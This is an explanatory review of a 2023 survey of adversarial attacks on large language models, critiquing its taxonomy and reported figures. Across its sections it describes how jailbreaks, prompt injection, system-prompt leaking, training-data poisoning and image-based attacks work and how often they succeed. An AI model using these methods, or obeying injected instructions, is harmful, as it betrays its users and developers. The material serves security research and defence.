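# "Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks" (Shayegani et al., 2023)

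## What the survey is and how it classifies attacks

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) is a review article by Erfan Shayegani, Md Abdullah Al Mamun, Yu Fu, Pedram Zaree, Yue Dong and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh, all of the University of California, Riverside. It reviews how people can craft inputs that make large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produce output that their makers tried to prevent or that an attacker chose. The authors posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 16 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and most of the LLM attacks they review also date from 2023.

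The survey is for researchers in natural language processing and computer security, so its long background chapter explains both language models and attacks. The team came from both fields. Dong leads Riverside's language processing group. Abu-Ghazaleh works on the security of computer systems, and his group's attacks on processors, graphics chips and headsets have led manufacturers to issue patches. The other four authors were doctoral students.

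Some reading lists wrongly give the survey as a paper of ACL 2024, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The association instead published a two-page abstract of a tutorial by the same group, Fu, Shayegan and colleagues (2024), *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks*, containing one paragraph of summary and the presenters' biographies. The title and the order of authors differ from the survey's, and the byline drops the last letter of Shayegani's name. The tutorial took place in Bangkok on 11 August 2024, and its opening slides, by Fu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), list two further contributors, Quazi Mishkatul Alam and Haz Sameen Shahgir. The mistake is understandable because the survey's abstract advertises slides for the ACL meeting. The conference's acceptance of a tutorial is no evidence that its reviewers examined the survey's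 figures.

### The background a reader needs

An LLM is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Everything already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier words, therefore shapes what comes next, and many attacks exploit this.

A network with only this training continues text. It follows requests poorly and reproduces the abuse and bias in its web data, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it instructions paired with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask people which answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful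 requests. Shayegani and colleagues call it alignment, a word that often has a wider meaning elsewhere.

Companies that build products on an LLM also write a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In one of the survey's figures, the system prompt tells the model to act as a meditation instructor. The software puts the system prompt before the user's input and sends both to the model as a single text. Nothing in that text reliably marks where the instructions end and the material to work on begins.

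Adversarial examples, inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model gives the output an attacker wants, are older than LLMs. Two research groups, Biggio's and Szegedy's, found them independently in 2013. A typical case is a picture of a stop sign with changes too small for a person to notice, which an image classifier reads as a speed limit sign. The attacker's tool is the gradient, which gives, for every number in the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones, and after each it pulls the input back if it has strayed further than a fixed distance ε from the original:

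$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct answer, $J$ is the model's error on that answer, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ is the operation that pulls the input back to within $\epsilon$ of the original.

Shayegani and colleagues also give a general formula that may confuse newcomers. In it, the attacker minimises $J(\theta, x_{adv}, y) + \lambda L_{adv}(\theta, x, x_{adv})$, where $y$ is again the correct answer. Taken literally, minimising the first term makes the model more accurate, which is the opposite of an attack. Their explanation adds that the attacker maximises the second term, although the formula minimises it. The formula makes sense if $y$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants and $L_{adv}$ is a penalty on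 visible changes. The pseudocode that follows gets the direction right by raising the error on the correct answer until the model's prediction flips.

Text is harder to attack this way than images are. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but words can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attacker on text has to swap whole characters or words and look for a combination that works.

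How much an attacker can do also depends on access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or its parameters before the last round of tuning. Many of the black-box attacks the survey covers involve only typing a cleverly worded request into a chatbot and reading the reply. Zhang and Ippolito, for example, got models to reveal their system prompts with a list of simple handwritten questions and fewer than twenty queries. The survey's introduction is therefore too narrow when it describes black-box attackers as limited to training a stand-in model on the target's answers, attacking the stand-in, and hoping the attack also works on the target.

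Most of the numbers in this literature are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the output it seeks.

### The five dimensions

Shayegani and colleagues present their classification in one table near the start of the survey. The rows below list its five columns, with a plain question added to each.

| Dimension | Question | Values in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Learning structure | What kind of system is the target? | Unimodal LLMs (text, code); multi-modal LLMs; emerging structures (augmented LLMs, federated LLMs) |
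| Injection source | Where does the hostile material enter? | During use: text prompt, multi-modal prompt, retrieved information, augmentation. During training: fine-tuning, alignment |
| Attacker access | How much does the attacker know about the model? | Black box; white box; mixed or grey box |
| Attack type | By what means does the attack work? | Context contamination; prompt injection (text, multi-modal); augmentation manipulation |
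| Attack goal | What does the attacker want? | Control generation; break alignment; degrade performance |

A unimodal model takes only text, while a multi-modal one also takes images or sound. An augmented LLM is connected to outside tools or sources, such as a search engine or a database. Several parties train a federated LLM together. Each trains a copy on its own private data, and a central server merges the copies.

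Context contamination is the authors' own term for filling the conversation with material that makes later harmful output more likely. In the introduction, prompt injection means an attempt to directly produce an output the attacker has chosen. The introduction does not define augmentation manipulation, but the name suggests tampering with the tools and sources around the model.

An attacker whose goal is to degrade performance wants the model to give worse answers or invent more facts. Breaking alignment means getting the model to produce content or a tone that its owners want to prevent, including private information. Controlling generation appears to be the table's name for the goal that the text treats as most ambitious, which is to produce output that harms whoever uses it, such as insecure code. Access, source, type and goal together make up what security researchers call a threat model,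 a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants.

### Alice, Charlie and Dana

The survey's introduction tells three stories to show why attacks on language models matter. Alice wants bomb-making instructions from a model trained to refuse such requests, and she manipulates her request until the model complies. Bob shops with an LLM browser extension, and Charlie, a dishonest seller, hides material in the text or pictures of his product page that makes the extension more likely to recommend his product. Dana writes software with an LLM assistant, accidentally gives it an adversarial example, and gets back code containing a backdoor, a hidden way in for an intruder.

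The authors leave the stories unclassified. Running them through the five dimensions gives roughly this:

| Dimension | Alice | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning structure | Unimodal LLM, text | Augmented LLM, and multi-modal if he uses pictures | Unimodal LLM, code |
| Injection source | Text prompt | Retrieved information | Text prompt |
| Attacker access | Black box, if she uses a public chatbot | Probably black box | Not stated |
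| Attack type | Probably context contamination | Context contamination or prompt injection | Probably prompt injection |
| Attack goal | Break alignment | Control generation | Control generation |

Alice's attack is easy to classify if she writes the request by hand. It is harder to classify if she uses an open model to compute a string of characters that defeats its safety training, then pastes that string into a commercial chatbot. She has white-box access to the first model and black-box access to the second. In the survey's text, grey-box access means partial knowledge of one model, so her attack fits none of the three definitions well. Zou and colleagues' attack, one of the most important in the survey, has this form.

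Charlie's story fits either of two attack types, depending on what he wrote on his page. The introduction describes him as contaminating the extension's context, but the chapter on text attacks defines prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the model treats data as instructions. A hidden order to praise the product would therefore be prompt injection, while fifty glowing fake reviews with no order would only contaminate the context.

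Dana's case exposes a more serious gap. She and Alice share an injection source, the text prompt, but Alice is the attacker and Dana is the victim. No column shows who attacks whom, which a defender has to know. A defender can reasonably be suspicious of what Alice types, but Dana's own request is honest, so the defender has to look for the hostile part in what she passed along with it. The same backdoor could also reach Dana even if nothing she submits is hostile. The survey reviews an attack by Yan and colleagues, called "virtual prompt injection", in which a small number of doctored examples in the tuning data teach a model to insert a chosen line into the code it writes (a harmless one, in their test). Despite the attack's name, its injection source is fine-tuning, not the prompt.

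### Where the scheme and the chapters part ways

Shayegani and colleagues divide their chapter on text attacks into jailbreaks and prompt injection, but the word "jailbreak" does not appear in the table. The closest term there is breaking alignment, which is a goal, while prompt injection is a type of attack. One attack can therefore be both. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page can make an assistant produce forbidden content for a user who never asked for it. The survey distinguishes the two terms in its text, but the table does not show the distinction.

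Something similar happens in the chapter on images, where the authors list three "adversarial goals" for their own image attack: jailbreak, context contamination and hidden prompt injection. The table lists the last two as attack types. The jailbreak chapter also uses context contamination to explain why certain jailbreaks work, such as those in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. Context contamination is therefore a type of attack, a goal, and a mechanism within another kind of attack.

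The chapters mostly follow the table's first column, the structure of the system under attack, but the survey classifies federated learning inconsistently. The table lists it as a separate structure and omits multi-agent LLMs, which the introduction's text adds as another. The later chapter has a heading for multi-agent systems, yet the only attacks under it are on federated learning. The parties in federated learning are agents in a loose sense, but the danger is that one of them sends a corrupted update while the shared model is still in training. In a multi-agent system in the usual sense, finished models pass messages to each other, and the danger is a hostile message. The survey discusses this second danger in the prompt injection chapter, in a paragraph on how one compromised agent could contaminate others through its output or shared memory. One of the example systems under the multi-agent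 heading is a language-understanding program from 2003, long before LLMs.

The five columns work better as a checklist for describing new attacks than as a way to sort attacks into exclusive categories. A description of a new attack is more useful when it states all five, and papers often leave one out. The survey itself does not manage to place each attack in only one category.

### Earlier and later surveys

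Shayegani and colleagues distinguish their survey from three earlier works. By their account, a 2022 survey by Qiu and colleagues covers attacks on earlier language systems, mostly ones that classify text rather than generate it. A 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues approaches trustworthy machine learning through the data, looking at misleading correlations and biased datasets, while Shayegani and colleagues group attacks by the kind of system targeted. The closest work is a 2023 position paper by Barrett and colleagues on the security risks of generative AI. It deals with the same models but covers only a few attack papers and focuses mostly on defence and wider risks such as deepfakes and targeted phishing. A broad collection of attacks on safety-trained chatbots was new in October 2023. The survey still overlaps with Qiu's, because it has its own section on the older attacks, including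 those that swap letters or substitute synonyms.

Later surveys classify attacks differently. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024) uses three categories: jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. Poisoning, which the 2023 table lists as a place where hostile material enters, becomes a separate type of attack. Jailbreaks get their own heading, which they lacked in the 2023 survey, but the distinction between them and prompt injection is still unclear. AutoDAN, a method that searches for fluent prompts to get past safety training, appears under prompt injection, though by most definitions it is a jailbreak. Chowdhury and colleagues cite "Shayegani et al. (2023)" as a discussion of white-box attacks, and mention context contamination and prompt injection in wording close to the survey's. The white-box description is odd, since much of the survey concerns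 attackers without white-box access.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys 272 studies, in a version that covers work up to May 2026. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for an analytical survey. It covers only jailbreaks and the defences against them, with three linked classifications for attacks, defences and the model weaknesses that attacks exploit. Attacks are divided first by access and then by technique. Training a stand-in model, which the 2023 introduction treats as the black-box attacker's only option, is one of many subcategories. Each attack receives every label that applies to it. With labelling of this kind, Charlie's product page could count as both contamination and injection.

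Hong and colleagues' main complaint is about measurement, which has no column in the 2023 scheme. They argue that an attack success rate depends on the model, the defence, the sample of requests, and the judge (often another LLM) that decides whether an output counts as harmful, not just on the attack. They tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, and found that a low rate can mean that the model failed to carry out the disguised request, not that it was safer. Rates also changed when they judged the same outputs again using a different description of the forbidden behaviour. This matters for the 2023 survey because it repeats success rates from many papers side by side. In their table of earlier work, Hong and colleagues list "Shayegani et al." as a survey that classifies attacks, defences and vulnerabilities and contains no experiments.

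*AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment* (Khanna, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) seems to draw on the survey but does not include it in its reference list. The paper introduces ALKALI, a collection of 9,000 hostile prompts, and uses it to test 21 models. Its three top categories are jailbreak, control generation and performance degradation, which match the three goals in the survey's table, including the unusual phrase "control generation". The appendix illustrates the theft of a system prompt with a grammar-correcting assistant whose instructions match the survey's example word for word, including an out-of-place ban on political topics. It also cites three web sources as "Seclify, 2023", "Willison, 2022b" and "Greshakeblog, 2023". The same three begin a longer list in the survey, in the same order, but none of them is in the paper's reference list.

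Text from the survey most likely entered the appendix without credit, though an intermediate document that resembles both papers could also explain the overlap. The borrowed categories matter for the benchmark because Khanna and colleagues treat a list of goals as a complete division of attacks. They classify prompts that hide instructions in outside content as control generation, but classify another 1,500 prompts labeled "prompt injection" as performance degradation. In the appendix, the example boxes for two kinds of performance degradation still contain the template's filler text instead of prompts.

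## Attacks through text: jailbreaks and prompt injection

Shayegani and colleagues define two main kinds of text attack. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A prompt injection gets a model to treat text it should only process as an instruction, and so to abandon the task its developer set. For example, a user might paste a command into a translation tool and get the tool to carry it out instead of translating it. This is a prompt injection even if the command is harmless.

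Hidden text on a web page can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak if it contains a request for forbidden material. To succeed, it has to make the assistant obey the page and then comply with a request that it would refuse from its own user. An early experiment suggests that these are separate obstacles. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) inserted commands to print a particular sentence into the user input of applications built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The success rate fell from 70.0% when the sentence was harmless to 58.6% when it was hateful and 49.3% when it called for killing. Better refusals alone would not stop commands that look harmless, and those can still do damage if the assistant can send email or spend money.

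Extracting a system prompt does not fit the definition of a jailbreak or a prompt injection well. Safety training does not normally forbid a model to repeat its instructions, so extraction is hardly a jailbreak. Whether it is an injection depends on the application. In a grammar checker, the user's text is material to correct, and a model that answers a question in that text is treating data as an instruction. In a general chatbot, the user is supposed to give instructions, so asking it to repeat the conversation so far is an ordinary request, even if the answer exposes something the developer wanted to keep private. Shayegani and colleagues classify both cases as a subtype of prompt injection called "prompt leaking". Their other subtype is "goal hijacking", in which the attacker replaces the application's task with a new one.

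Two widely used reference documents from 2025 define these attacks differently from the survey. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies them first by who the attacker is. Attacks by the system's own user are direct prompting attacks, which include jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt. Attacks in which the hostile text arrives through a source such as a web page are indirect prompt injections. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and lists system prompt leakage separately. Alice's handwritten request for bomb-making instructions is therefore a prompt injection under OWASP's definition but not under the survey's, and anyone comparing "prompt injection" success rates has to check which definition was used.

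### Why safety training fails

Shayegani and colleagues take their explanation of jailbreaks from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways safety training goes wrong.

Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can add an innocent-looking instruction to begin the answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Refusing that instruction would go against the model's training to be helpful. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is very unlikely to follow, because in ordinary text people rarely agree enthusiastically and then decline. The model then answers the harmful question.

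Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the phrase. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests with the agreeable opening and 6% with a neutral greeting. A related attack, which forbids the words that usually appear in refusals, worked on 25% of requests. It worked on none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage an apology. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training method, which typically penalises a model for drifting far from its pretrained version while it learns to refuse.

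Their other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining data is much broader than safety training data, so a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, which GPT-4 had learned to read. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. Requests in rare formats, or with sensitive words split into pieces, exploit the same gap.

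Both explanations are inferences from the models' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so outsiders could not check, for instance, whether it lacked encoded requests. The experiments with altered phrases, though, support the competing-objectives explanation fairly directly.

Shayegani and colleagues treat context contamination as a case of competing objectives. In their main example, Li and colleagues tried in 2023 to get ChatGPT to reveal people's email addresses. Direct requests and the usual jailbreaks had stopped working. Li's team then added a made-up reply to the prompt, in which ChatGPT appeared to have already accepted the scenario, and put the real question after it. The false acceptance made ChatGPT more likely to keep cooperating.

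This is a good account of attacks that supply the start of a compliant answer. But the survey also applies the term to computed nonsense strings and to word games that get around a filter. A definition this wide excludes very little, because every attack through a prompt changes the context to make some output more likely.

Shayegani and colleagues also report that attacks combining the two failures had a 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. No single attack achieved this. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of 28 attacks worked on it. The best single attack worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and a different one worked on 84% of those to Claude. On a larger set of 317 requests, they ran only the three strongest attacks, and at least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99%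 of those to Claude. The combined attacks did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it could not follow such complicated input, but simpler attacks did, mostly role play. The 100% is still a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could do in 2023, since such a person would also try one attack after another, but it is a poor measure of any particular technique.

### Jailbreaks written by hand

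Most early jailbreaks came from ordinary users, who shared them on forums. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 6,387 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and May 2023, and identified 666 of them as jailbreaks, largely from the tags users had given them. To test the jailbreaks, they had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They paired each question with each of 24 jailbreak prompts, gave each pair to five models five times, and counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question.

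Shayegani and colleagues copy the resulting averages correctly, from 64.8% for Vicuna to 89.0% for Dolly, both open models. They mention that Dolly also answered 85.7% of the questions with no jailbreak, but leave out the same baseline for the other four models, which changes how the averages look:

| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 24 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 70.8% | 99.4% |
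| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.9% | 99.9% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 65.5% | 89.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 89.0% | 94.1% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 64.8% | 89.5% |

Dolly had almost no safety training, so its 89.0% rate is weak evidence of how well jailbreaks work. The baselines are high partly because the 13 topics include political lobbying and legal advice, which the models mostly answered without a jailbreak. On lobbying, the average jailbreak lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 96.7% to 90.8%. The clearest effect is on requests about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5's rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 52.8% with an average one and 99.3% with the best. The last column is the most worrying because an attacker would look for the best prompt and reuse it.

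For the final version of their study, Shen and colleagues extended the collection to December 2023, found 1,405 jailbreaks, and tested 55 of them on six models. The average for GPT-3.5 changed little, from 70.8% to 68.5%. Over the full year, jailbreak prompts got longer month by month, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updated models. This reverses a finding from the early version, which Shayegani and colleagues used. They report that prompts were getting shorter and take this as a sign of growing expertise.

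A second test from the same year, *MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), found very different rates. It tried 85 known jailbreaks on four chatbots, with 17,000 queries to each. They succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% on Google's Bard. The GPT-4 rate is about a tenth of the average in the table above. *MasterKey* covered only four areas that every provider prohibited, but this explains only part of the difference, because on illegal activity alone GPT-4's rate was still 52.1% in Shen and colleagues' study and 6.76% in *MasterKey*. The choice of prompts probably matters a lot too, since Shen and colleagues drew theirs from the most widely shared families of jailbreaks, which had presumably spread because they worked.

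### Jailbreaks written by machines

Deng and colleagues then trained a model to write new jailbreaks. They had inferred from response times that Bard and Bing Chat checked answers for forbidden words while generating them, and they wrote one jailbreak by hand that avoided this check. They added it to the 85 known prompts, used ChatGPT to enlarge the collection by rephrasing it, and trained Vicuna on the result. Finally, they tested the model's prompts on real chatbots and rewarded it for the ones that worked. The trained model's jailbreaks succeeded on 14.51% of queries to Bard and 13.63% of those to Bing Chat, and Shayegani and colleagues report both figures accurately. These rates are low compared with those of hand-written prompts on GPT-3.5, but more than twenty times those of the old prompts on the same two chatbots.

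Zou and colleagues (2023) dispensed with readable language. As Shayegani and colleagues describe it, their method looks for a suffix, a string of characters to put after a forbidden question, that makes the model likely to open its answer with agreement. It needs white-box access, because it uses the model's gradients to decide which pieces of the string to swap. Written as a formula, the search is for the suffix $s$ that solves

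$$\max_{s} \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

where each $x_i$ is a forbidden question, $y_i$ is the opening of a compliant answer to it, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to that opening. The questions and openings stay fixed and only the suffix changes. This is competing objectives again, with a computer searching for the text that tips the balance.

Because the sum runs over many questions, the result is one suffix that works on most of them. Zou's team also optimised it on several open models at once, including two sizes of Vicuna, and it also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. OpenAI's models were the most vulnerable of these, probably because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT and so had similar weaknesses. The attack succeeded against Claude only about 2.1% of the time, which Zou's team attributed to an input filter. They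 got past the filter by first playing a word-substitution game with the chatbot.

Companies had been patching popular jailbreaks one at a time, but an automated search that starts from random text can produce a new jailbreak suffix whenever the old one stops working. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that manual patching could no longer keep up, and their argument is sound for suffixes of this kind.

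### Why a model obeys its data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on programs that send commands to a database in the language SQL. If a program pastes a user's input directly into a command, the user can type SQL and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. The software developer Simon Willison wanted the same separation in GPT-3, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but did not know whether anyone could build it.

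Unlike a database, a language model has no fixed rules about which words are commands. It has learned from examples to follow instructions in its input. Training that improves this ability also makes the model better at spotting instructions in text that should be treated as data. A developer can add markers to show where the data starts, but the markers are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. Perez and Ribeiro found that their injected commands worked 43.6% of the time on their own and 58.6% after a ten-character divider.

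Putting the system prompt in a separate field did not prevent its extraction in 2023. Shayegani and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and Ippolito in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received their system prompts through a dedicated field in OpenAI's API, while Vicuna received the system prompt and user input as a single text. A few simple questions extracted the prompt in 89% of cases from GPT-3.5, 81.9% from GPT-4 and 73.1% from Vicuna. Zhang and Ippolito advised companies not to treat system prompts as secrets.

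Shayegani and colleagues try to explain prompt injection, like jailbreaks, by competing objectives. They suggest that the attacker gets the model to prioritise following instructions over language modelling, which would otherwise lead it to recognise the data as data. This is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with their account of jailbreaks, in which language modelling helps the attacker. Predicting the next word does not obviously teach a model which parts of a text it should obey. The missing boundary between instructions and data explains the attacks well enough on its own.

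### Prompt injection in applications

Perez and Ribeiro posted their paper in November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release. They tested attacks on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website, such as a grammar corrector and a tool that classifies tweets. Their best attack hijacked the task in 58.6% of attempts. For prompt leaking, Shayegani and colleagues give a success rate of 28.6%, but the original result is 23.6%, an error that doesn't affect the survey's argument. Small changes in wording had a larger effect, with three similar phrasings of the leaking attack succeeding 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time.

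Commercial products are harder to attack than sample applications. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried known attacks on ten commercial products and had only partial success, on two of them. Some products treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse. Others rephrased it before passing it on, or accepted and returned text only in a set format. They then designed an attack with three parts: text that looks like normal use of the product, a separator that makes the task appear finished, and the attacker's own request. A second model writes the parts and revises them based on the product's responses.

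Liu and colleagues tested 36 products, with five kinds of request and five attempts at each. Shayegani and colleagues report that this achieved "86.1% in prompt leaking attacks" and, "additionally", that 31 of the 36 products were susceptible. These are the same result, since 31/36 is 86.1%. It is the share of products on which at least one kind of request worked, not the rate for prompt leaking. The detailed results show prompt leaking in 13 products, or 36% of the total. Liu and colleagues marked that test as not applicable for the other 18 vulnerable products, in some cases because the product seemed to have no conventional system prompt.

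The figure of 31 should be treated with some caution. In their pilot, the researchers noted that chatbots are meant to answer general questions, so getting one to do so hardly counts as an attack, and the pilot's two chatbots are also among the 36 products. The researchers also could not always tell whether an extracted prompt was real or made up by the model, so they asked the companies. Ten confirmed the weaknesses, including the maker of Notion, a popular note-taking application.

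The "virtual prompt injection" of Yan and colleagues takes place earlier, during training. As Shayegani and colleagues describe it, Yan's team added a hidden instruction to each of a set of questions on a chosen topic and collected a model's slanted answers. They then removed the instruction and mixed the questions and answers into the data used for instruction tuning. About 52 such examples, or 0.1% of the data for an open model called Alpaca, raised its share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%, even though users' conversations contained no hostile text. The attack doesn't depend on the model treating data as an instruction, so the remedy is to check the training data.

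### Are bigger models easier to attack?

In a passage titled "Bigger Is Not Better!", Shayegani and colleagues argue that larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. They connect this with inverse scaling, the finding that models get worse at some tasks as they grow.

The survey's best evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable comes from Perez and Ribeiro, who ran the same hijacking attack on five versions of GPT-3. From the least to the most capable, the success rates were 13.8%, 29.5%, 23.8%, 30.5% and 58.6%. The rate rose overall, but unevenly. By far the largest jump was between two versions of the same top model, davinci, and changes in training could easily account for it. In Zhang and Ippolito's study, Vicuna was smaller and leaked least, as the survey's argument predicts, but GPT-4 leaked less than GPT-3.5.

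Jailbreaks written by hand, however, mostly work less well on larger models. Deng and colleagues found GPT-4 about three times as resistant as GPT-3.5. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the known jailbreaks, but they expect the larger model to be weaker against advanced attacks that use its extra abilities. For example, GPT-4 could read requests encoded in Base64, while 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to them were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read them. Wei and colleagues make the more cautious claim that scale can "shift the attack surface".

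None of these comparisons changed size alone. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in its data and safety training, and OpenAI had not published the size of either model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes within the same families. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. When trained on examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist them. Spending more computing power on an attack made it more successful, whether or not the model had been trained on attacks.

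*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a large public competition in 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 AI agents built on leading models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Robustness had only a limited correlation with a model's size or general capability. Low attack success rates on weak models also call for the caution that Hong and colleagues urged, since such a model may have failed at the disguised task.

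When a model gains an ability, such as reading an encoding, attackers can therefore use it until safety training covers it too, but bigger models aren't easier to attack in general.

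## Attacks through images and through connected systems

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each colour at each point. An attacker can change all of them slightly, and the gradient shows which way to push each one. The standard problem is to find an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} J(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

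As before, $J$ is the model's error on the correct answer $y$, and each number may differ by at most $\epsilon$ from its value in the original image $x$.

A toy classifier with two inputs shows how this works. It multiplies the inputs by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first input and increases the second. Changing each by $\epsilon$ = 0.2 gives (0.1, 0.4), which lowers the score to −0.2 and flips the label. The score drops by $\epsilon$ times the combined size of the weights, here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

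The survey's pseudocode increases the loss in this way, unlike its printed formula, but leaves out the constraint on how far each input can move. It uses $\epsilon$ as the size of each step and keeps taking steps until the label changes. With steps of 0.1, the toy attack would need two steps and move each input by 0.2, twice the supposed limit.

Words can't be changed in such small steps, and they also offer far fewer options. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated that a picture of that size can take about $10^{362507}$ forms. The 32 words that fit in the same space in the model's input allow about $10^{128}$ combinations.

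They also compared the two kinds of attack on MiniGPT-4, an open model that joins a vision encoder to Vicuna. They searched for an image, and separately for a 32-token text string, that made the model as likely as possible to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired each result with 40 harmful requests and checked ten answers to each request by hand.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Attack image | Attack text |
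|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The text search took about 12 times as much computing and still did worse. On violence and crime, the attack text even lowered the rate. The attack image in this table could take any form, but a panda photograph with each pixel value changed by at most 16/255 of the full range also beat the text on every type except disinformation.

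Images are easier to attack than text, but the early failures of text attacks made text seem safer than it was. Qi and colleagues warned that better search methods for text might narrow the gap, and the suffix attack by Zou's team soon showed that text searches could work. Shayegani and colleagues report that Carlini's team found the text attacks of the time too weak to defeat safety training, succeeded with images on three open models, and predicted stronger text attacks.

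### Kinds of image attack

The simplest attack, which needs no mathematics, is to write words in the picture for the model to read. In an example from the survey, Greshake and colleagues put the word "dog" in several places on a photograph of a cat, and the open model LLaVA sometimes called the animal a dog. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing also followed written instructions in images. This is prompt injection through a picture, and it becomes more dangerous as models get better at reading.

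People can easily notice visible text, so other attacks compute a pattern instead. With white-box access, an attacker can choose the words the model should produce and adjust the image until those words become likely. Carlini's team chose only the beginning of a toxic answer, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose a whole sentence and used sound recordings as well as images. In one version, the sentence is an instruction that the model appears to give itself, such as a promise to talk like a pirate. It stays in the conversation and shapes later answers, a clear case of context contamination.

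Qi and colleagues made their image to elicit sentences insulting one gender, one race and humanity in general. The image also made the model more willing to explain how to commit crimes, so one image worked for many requests, as Zou's suffix did in text.

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the survey's authors, describes an attack that needs much less access. It uses only the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Developers of many open models take a public encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and leave it unchanged when they train the rest of the system. An attacker can therefore study the encoder without having the language model.

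The attack splits a forbidden request in two. The text asks a vague, harmless-looking question about whatever is in the picture, and the picture supplies the forbidden subject. To disguise that subject, the attacker starts from a harmless image and solves

$$\min_{x'} \|E(x') - E(x_{\text{harm}})\|_2$$

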